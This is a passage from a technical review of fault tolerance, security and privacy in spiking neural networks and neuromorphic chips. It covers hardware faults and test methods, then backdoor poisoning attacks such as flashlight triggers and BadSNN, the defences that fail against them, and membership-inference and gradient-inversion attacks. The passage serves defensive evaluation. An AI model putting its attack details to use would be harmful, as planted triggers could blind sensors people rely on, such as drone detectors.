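Suppose the thresholds of many copies of the example neuron follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. With an input of 0.6, the healthy design first fires at step 3. About 53% of the copies also first fire at step 3, while 16% fire earlier, 29% fire later and 2% never fire. This variation would badly degrade a code based on first-spike times, but would affect a count over many neurons less because early and late neurons partly cancel out.

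The effects of temperature are harder to average out because they tend to shift many neurons in the same direction. If warming reduced every neuron's decay factor from 0.5 to 0.4, all neurons with an input of 0.6 and an unchanged threshold of 1 would stop firing. An outdoor device therefore needs tests at both ends of its temperature range, not just at room temperature.

Some chips store weights in memristors, components whose electrical resistance the chip can set. Even at its highest resistance, a memristor conducts a little, so a weight of zero still passes some current. If that current is 1% of the maximum, 100 active inputs with zero weights add as much as one input with the largest weight. *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems*, a 2025 review by Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, describes a remedy that stores the most important part of each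 weight with fewer bits per memristor. In simulations, this raised accuracy to up to 8.8 times that of earlier designs with one-bit memristors and up to 1.8 times that of designs with two-bit ones. These ratios mostly reflect how badly the earlier designs performed, rather than the accuracy a buyer would get.

Memristors can also be stuck at high or low conductance. In simulations with MNIST, *Neural Coding in Spiking Neural Networks* found that stuck-high devices did more harm than stuck-low ones once more than 1% of devices were faulty. The input images are mostly empty, so a weight stuck near zero disturbs the network less. Variation also matters in other new devices, and Pavanello and colleagues cite a network of magnetic components that lost about 10% of its accuracy under moderate variation.

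Ageing and radiation can change these components further. In *Effect of gamma radiation on electrical properties of diffusive memristor devices* (2023), an artificial neuron built around a memristor fired much more often after irradiation at the same supply voltage. A memristor's lifetime also depends on its setting and the current through it, so developers can assign important weights to the devices likely to last longest.

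A spiking network can perform better or worse on a chip than it did in simulation. The Swedish drone detector, for example, found more drones on its chip than in simulation. To measure the difference, developers should run the same recordings on both and compare every label. They should keep software settings identical, since batch order or a change of processor can alter labels even without a hardware fault. Testing one chip is not enough, and even five may be too few. If 10% of copies are poor, a test of five has a 59% chance of including none of them. Testing every copy is safer for analogue chips, but the test must be short.

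### Short tests for every chip

A full test set takes too long to run in a factory, where each chip gets only a few seconds of testing. The solution is to use a small set of inputs that are especially likely to reveal faults.

Inputs are good for detecting faults when the most active output neuron has only a narrow lead over the next. If the two neurons fire 8 and 7 times, a fault that removes two spikes from the first changes the answer, but it would not if they fired 12 and 2 times. One method ranks recordings by this lead, simulates faults and keeps each recording that detects a fault the others miss. Another method adds adversarial examples, which also lie close to the boundary between two answers.

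According to the review by Spyrou and colleagues, such methods typically need tens to hundreds of inputs. A newer approach uses training to create one artificial input that activates all neurons and carries the effects of faults to the output. This input is about as long as a few ordinary recordings and, according to the review, still detects a high share of faults. The test covers only the kinds of fault its designers considered, so a buyer should ask for the list of those faults as well as the percentage detected.

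A device can store a short test and repeat it when idle, but the operator has to choose the interval. With a daily test, a fault that starts at a random time goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average and for up to 24 hours.

Some monitors run all the time. One counts a neuron's output spikes and resets whenever an input spike arrives, so a high count reveals a neuron that fires without input. Another raises an alarm if the membrane potential stays above the threshold for more than two clock cycles, which would detect the example neuron with a lost reset. The chip can then switch the faulty neuron off. In the digit network, switching off a saturated output neuron would raise accuracy from about 10% to about 88%.

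### Making faults less harmful

Switching off a hidden neuron does little harm if the network was trained with dropout, because it has learned to work with neurons missing. Developers can also flip weight bits at random during training. In a similar approach, *Multi-Objective Optimization for Size and Resilience of Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) tested five versions of each candidate network on balancing a pole, giving the eighth bit of every weight a 10% chance of being flipped, and favoured the networks that kept working.

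The standard hardware protection is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit vote on the result. *ReSpawn* (2021) rejects it because tripling a complete network takes too much extra hardware. Tripling only the output layer takes much less. The digit network has 6,518 neurons, of which ten are in the output layer, so tripling those ten would add 20 neurons, or 0.3%, plus copies of their weights. This would remove the most damaging single-neuron faults in the campaign, provided that the voting circuit works.

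If a test finds a memory cell stuck at 1, another remedy, which needs no extra copies, is for the chip to rearrange the weight's bits so that the faulty cell holds the lowest bit. If that cell originally held bit 6, a weight of 12 then becomes 13 instead of 76.

The table compares the overhead and benefit of several remedies.

| Remedy | Overhead | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Triple copies of ODIN's memory (Nijsink and colleagues) | Three times the memory, about 5% more logic | Corrects any single wrong copy, but the beam test did not measure the gain |
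| Continued learning on ODIN (Nijsink and colleagues) | 21% more logic, no extra memory | Often higher accuracy late in long simulations |
| Evolving networks with flipped bits (*Multi-Objective Optimization*) | Five faulty versions to test per candidate | Twice the average resilience score |
| Training on the faulty hardware (Pavanello and colleagues) | A chip that can learn | Impact of faults reduced by 15% on average and up to 30% |
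| Moving computation to healthy cores (Cao and colleagues) | About 27% on the busiest cores | All affected neurons recovered, compared with 22.1% for the best rival |

Continued learning is less certain to help than triple copies. In simulations using the flip rate measured in the beam, ODIN trained again after each period of exposure. With 20-hour periods, learning made little difference. With 120-hour periods, accuracy could drop early with or without learning, but it was often higher later with learning. All the long beam runs had learning switched on, and two still failed abruptly.

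On a chip with 4,096 cores, a 0.1% chance of a permanent fault in each core makes at least one fault 98% likely. The usual repair copies the affected neurons' weights and membrane potentials to healthy cores, but it fails when those cores have no free memory. Cao and colleagues' method, which is meant for large chips, moves only the computation and leaves the data on the faulty core. A healthy core reads the data, updates the neurons and writes the new potentials back.

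The figures for this method come from a simulated chip with 92.2% of its memory in use and half of its cores faulty, which is far more extreme than most operators will face. On a chip 86% full, copying neurons largely preserved accuracy until 20% to 25% of cores had failed. At about 99% full, accuracy with the copying methods collapsed when around 5% of cores had failed, so the new method matters most when memory is nearly full.

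The method also assumes that a test has already located the fault and that the core's memory and connections still work. If either has failed, the chip has to retire the whole core. The 27% overhead excludes congestion between cores, so it could be higher on a real chip.

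## Checking for planted triggers and leaks of training data

A chip that passes every hardware test can still run a network that someone sabotaged during training. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger the network works normally, so good accuracy on clean test data is no evidence that it is free of backdoors. For example, the power station's detector might find every drone in testing but report "no drone" whenever a light flashes in a particular rhythm.

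Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to a small share of the examples and label those examples with the answer they want the trigger to produce. The network learns this association along with its normal task. Anyone who supplies the recordings can do this, as can a company that trains the network for a client.

Training data can also leak. Someone with access to the finished network, or to the updates that devices exchange during training, may be able to learn about the people or places in the recordings.

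### Triggers that move or flash

A typical trigger in a photograph is a small coloured square in one corner. Event data allow fewer colours, because a pixel in a frame can only show brightening, darkening, both or neither. But a recording has many frames, so the trigger can also move or change over time.

Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaky Spikes*, poisoned 0.1% to 10% of the training data of spiking networks. Their triggers included a fixed square, a square that moves two pixels per frame, and a faint pattern that a second network generates separately for every recording and frame. The table shows results for strong versions of the first two. The success rate is the percentage of inputs with the trigger to which the network assigns the attacker's chosen label.

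| Event data | Clean accuracy, fixed square | Success rate | Clean accuracy, moving square | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (digits) | 99.4% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS (photographs) | 67.7% | 100% | 68.2% | 100% |
| DVS128 Gesture | 92.0% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| N-Caltech101 (objects) | 76.5% | 99.4% | 76.2% | 98.5% |

A gesture network without a backdoor reached 90% in the same study, so accuracy on clean inputs does not reveal a backdoor. But for the attack to work on the photographs and gestures, a fixed square had to cover about 10% of the image. The attack also often failed on the small gesture dataset when few examples were poisoned.

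Looking through the recordings is an unreliable way to find planted triggers. Abad and colleagues showed 25 people sets of four images, with a trigger in one image of each set. On average, 51% found the fixed square and 73% found the moving one. Only 4% found the faint pattern at low strength, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

A trigger can be physical once the network is in use. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) reproduced triggers by shining a household flashlight or a red laser pointer at an event camera, and the laser worked equally well from different positions and distances. An intruder who cannot edit events inside the device could therefore still activate a backdoor planted during training.

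Newer attacks avoid leaving the signs a defender would look for first. *T-Backdoor* (2026) uses triggers that preserve the spikes, so a check on the number of events would probably miss them. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) redistributes events in time and leaves the labels correct, so checking labels does not help.

*BadSNN* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) describes a backdoor attack that leaves the training data unchanged. The attacker controls the training and shows the network some examples of the target class twice, once with normal neurons and once with an abnormal threshold and leak. The network learns to associate unusual spike activity with that class, and the attacker later designs small input changes that cause such activity. The backdoor withstood five defences, including some based on pruning and retraining. The delivered network runs with normal neuron settings, so inspecting those settings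 would not reveal the attack.

### How defences for conventional networks fared

Abad and colleagues adapted four defences to spiking networks and event data.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial brain stimulation | Stimulates neurons and looks for any that force one answer | Flagged clean networks, and named the wrong target class for poisoned ones |
| STRIP | Blends an input with clean ones and flags it if the answer hardly varies | Could not separate clean inputs from triggered ones |
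| Spectral signatures | Removes statistical outliers from the training data and retrains | Success rates stayed between 96% and 100% |
| Fine-pruning | Removes suspicious neurons and retrains on clean data | Often worked, but less reliably against moving triggers |

Artificial brain stimulation, a method for detecting planted triggers, relies on the activation functions of conventional networks, which spiking neurons lack. STRIP, another detection method, blends each input with others and needs the network's predictions to vary when the input is clean, but on event data the predictions hardly varied for any input.

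Fine-pruning worked best, mostly because of the retraining. Pruning alone lowered clean accuracy and left the backdoor working. An attacker who expects fine-pruning can prepare for it, for example by poisoning fewer examples or keeping the backdoor out of the layer that defenders usually prune. In one such test on gestures, the attack's success rate was 79% before fine-pruning and 89% afterwards. Defenders should therefore not limit pruning to the last convolutional layer.

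*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents a defence designed for spiking networks that detects backdoors from abnormal margins in the membrane potentials over time. It needs no extra data or knowledge of the attack. Detection was nearly perfect on the benchmarks, and a companion method that restricts signals entering the neurons cut attack success rates to as little as 2.8% on average. This is the most promising option so far, but it predates *BadSNN* and the two timing attacks of 2026, so a buyer should ask for tests against those.

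### Was this record in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. If a network was trained on scans of patients with a certain disease, an attacker who correctly infers that someone's scan was included learns that person's diagnosis without seeing the scan.

The attack works because networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Guan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *On the Privacy Risks of Spiking Neural Networks*, compared the target's confidence in the true label with the average confidence of similar reference networks, half of which had trained on the record:

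membership score = confidence of the target network / average confidence of the reference networks

If the target's confidence is 95% and the reference networks average 60%, the score is 1.58, which suggests that the record was in the target's training data. If both are at 95%, the score is 1 and the record is just easy to classify.

The table gives the AUROC of this attack, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. All networks use the ResNet18 architecture. The last column gives results for a stronger version of the attack, which blanks out random parts of the input and averages the answers.

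| Photographs | Network | Accuracy | Standard attack | With random blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Spiking, converted, 1 step | 86.1% | 0.599 | 0.638 |
| CIFAR-10 | Spiking, converted, 4 steps | 88.2% | 0.626 | 0.647 |
| CIFAR-10 | Spiking, trained directly, 4 steps | 87.0% | 0.639 | 0.676 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 90.9% | 0.638 | Not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | Spiking, converted, 2 steps | 62.1% | 0.728 | 0.783 |
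| CIFAR-100 | Spiking, converted, 4 steps | 63.9% | 0.776 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | Spiking, trained directly, 4 steps | 66.9% | 0.596 | 0.621 |
| CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 69.5% | 0.825 | Not reported |

More time steps make the converted networks more accurate, but also make them leak more about their training data. With one step, each neuron can only fire or stay silent, so the confidence scores for training records and unseen records overlap more. Random blanking then removes much of the apparent advantage over conventional networks, although a fair comparison would also use it against the conventional network.

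The training method makes a difference in Guan and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it doesn't. On CIFAR-100, the directly trained network is more accurate than the converted one with four steps and leaks far less, but on CIFAR-10 it leaks slightly more. A developer cannot infer the risk from the number of steps alone.

AUROC also understates the risk to individuals. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, the standard attack identified 12% of members for the four-step converted spiking network on CIFAR-100 and about 20% for the conventional network. If half of the candidate records are members, 12 of every 13 records flagged for the spiking network were in its training data.

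Results on other data are mixed. According to the review of earlier work in *Characterizing Privacy Leakage in Spiking Neural Networks* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026), *Are Neuromorphic Architectures Inherently Privacy-preserving?* (2024) found that spiking networks leaked less than conventional ones throughout, while *Membership Privacy Evaluation in Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) found that they could leak more on event data. In the latter study, going from four to eight time steps raised the attack's accuracy on event recordings of digits from 51.4% to 52.3%, barely above guessing.

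Moshruba and Parsa also tried to reduce leakage by changing how neurons fire. Encoding pictures of clothes as bursts of spikes lowered the attack's AUROC from 0.534 to 0.502, while adding random noise did not reliably lower it. Bursts reduced the network's accuracy, but neurons whose dynamics adapt to recent activity leaked less without that loss. These tests used an older attack that barely beat guessing even without these changes, so the gains might not hold against the attack of Guan and colleagues.

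### Rebuilding data from shared updates

In federated learning, devices train a common network without sharing their recordings. Each device calculates how the weights should change and sends only this gradient to a server. But the gradient depends on the device's data, so an attacker who intercepts it can start with a blank image, calculate the gradient that image would produce, and adjust the image until the two gradients match.

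Aksu, Martinez del Rincon and Alouani (2025), in *Privacy in Federated Learning with Spiking Neural Networks*, adapted three such attacks and ran them on LeNet, a small conventional network, and on a spiking version of it. They used a separate classifier to check whether each rebuilt image showed the right class or person. The table gives results for one attack. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

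| Images | Recognised, conventional | Recognised, spiking | Similarity, conventional | Similarity, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.3% | 37.8% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.6% | 22.8% | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Faces | 97.3% | 32.2% | 0.91 | 0.28 |

Across all three attacks, the recognition rate was about 49 percentage points lower for the spiking network. On event recordings of gestures, it was no better than chance. In one worrying exception, the judge identified 83.8% of the faces that another attack rebuilt from the spiking network, even though the similarity was only 0.05. Either identifying details remain in images that look like noise, or the judge is unreliable.

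The results show that these attacks work badly on spiking networks, but not that the gradients contain too little information to rebuild the data. The search for a matching image has to pass through the firing rule, so weak gradients can stall it, just as they make a network look robust to altered inputs. The tests also used small, untrained networks.

A simple case shows that spikes alone do not protect the data. Suppose a network receives the same raw image at every time step, its first layer is fully connected, and each neuron has a bias, a constant added to its input. For one neuron and one training image:

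gradient of a weight = pixel value · sum of the neuron's error signals over time

gradient of the bias = sum of the neuron's error signals over time

Dividing the weight's gradient by the sum of the error signals gives the pixel value exactly, as long as the sum is not zero. If the gradient is 0.4 and the error signals add up to 0.5, the pixel is 0.8. The surrogate gradient affects both numbers equally, so it cancels out. This shortcut does not apply directly to gradients averaged over many images or to networks that start with a convolutional layer, like the ones tested. But it rules out any general claim that surrogate gradients keep data private.

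### Rebuilding typical inputs from a finished network

Model inversion needs only the trained network. The attacker adjusts an input until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class, which yields a typical member of that class rather than a particular training record. The attack matters most when a class is a single person, as in face recognition.

Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, found in simulation that the imperfections of memristor chips do not hinder model inversion. For one digit, the structural similarity between the reconstructed image and the closest real test image was 0.368 for the software network and 0.360 for the same network on simulated memristors. Further hardware changes had very different effects on MNIST.

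| Change to the simulated chip | Accuracy | Similarity of rebuilt images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 0.328 |
| Drifting weights | 95.6% | 0.351 |
| Noisy weights | 78.9% | 0.211 |
| Bit errors in weights | 73.0% | 0.406 |
| Shifted thresholds | 70.2% | 0.498 |
| Deleted spikes | 70.2% | 0.328 |

Shifted thresholds and deleted spikes reduced accuracy by the same amount, but only the shifted thresholds made the rebuilt images more lifelike, so accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Noisy weights seem to protect the data, but the attack's settings affect the results about as much as some of these faults do. Removing one smoothing term from the attack raised the average similarity from 0.323 to 0.401, though similarity also varied much more between digits. The attacker in these tests knows all the trained weights, and nobody has yet repeated the tests on a physical chip.

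Overall, spiking networks show a modest advantage against standard attacks in the privacy experiments. Better-adapted attacks reduce this advantage, so the experiments do not establish that spiking itself removes private information.

### Power use and response time

A device can also leak information through physical side effects of its computation, known as side channels. Spiking hardware's power consumption rises and falls with the network's activity. The survey by Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues describes measurements on FPGAs that revealed the neuron type and tracked spiking activity, even in larger convolutional networks.

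Response time can also leak information. If a network stops as soon as it is confident, an observer can infer from a quick answer that the input was easy. A fixed response time would hide this, and dummy spikes could mask the power signal, but both would use some of the energy that spiking saves. The survey calls for countermeasures designed for spiking hardware. Until these exist, operators can at least restrict physical access to the device and its power supply.

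### Checks before and during use

The most useful safeguard against backdoors is a record of who made each recording, who labelled it, and which code and neuron settings produced the final weights. Digital fingerprints of the files reveal later changes. A record of the data alone would not have revealed the attack in *BadSNN*, so a buyer who cannot trust the trainer should have the network retrained under their own control.

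The next step is to screen for triggers by adding moving squares, flashes and small timing changes to clean recordings of every class. The tester can then look for a pattern that sends many different inputs to the same answer. For an event camera, the test should include real lights pointed at the lens. Passing this test clears the network only of the triggers tried, so it is also worth running a detector made for spiking networks and retraining the network on recordings the buyer made.

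Federated learning makes screening harder. In *Spikewhisper* (2024), each attacking device poisons different frames with its own part of the trigger, so no device's data contains the whole trigger. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of all updates. This protects individual gradients but also hides the poisoned ones.

For privacy, developers should run a current membership attack on the finished network and report how many members it identifies at a low false-alarm rate. Such a test can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out. Differentially private training gives a guarantee against all attacks on the trained network. It limits how far each record can move the weights at each training step and then adds random noise. For any possible result of training:

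probability with the record ≤ e^ε · probability without it + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, no membership attack can identify more than about 2.7% of members if ε is 1, or 7.4% if ε is 2. The guarantee covers single records, so if one person contributed ten recordings, their effective ε is ten times as large. Developers should therefore set the limit on ε per person.

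The noise lowers accuracy, as *DPSNN* (2022) acknowledged for spiking networks, and the size of the loss depends on the spike code. Moshruba and Parsa trained networks on images of digits and clothes with ε between 0.5 and 2. At the lowest, strictest values of ε, a code based on delayed bursts lost the most accuracy, but it caught up with an ordinary rate code as ε rose. A code with random bursts stayed about 7 percentage points behind the rate code, so a firing pattern chosen to reduce leakage can lose more accuracy when formal protection is added. The noise is likely to lower accuracy most for rare classes, such as drones, because they have few training examples.
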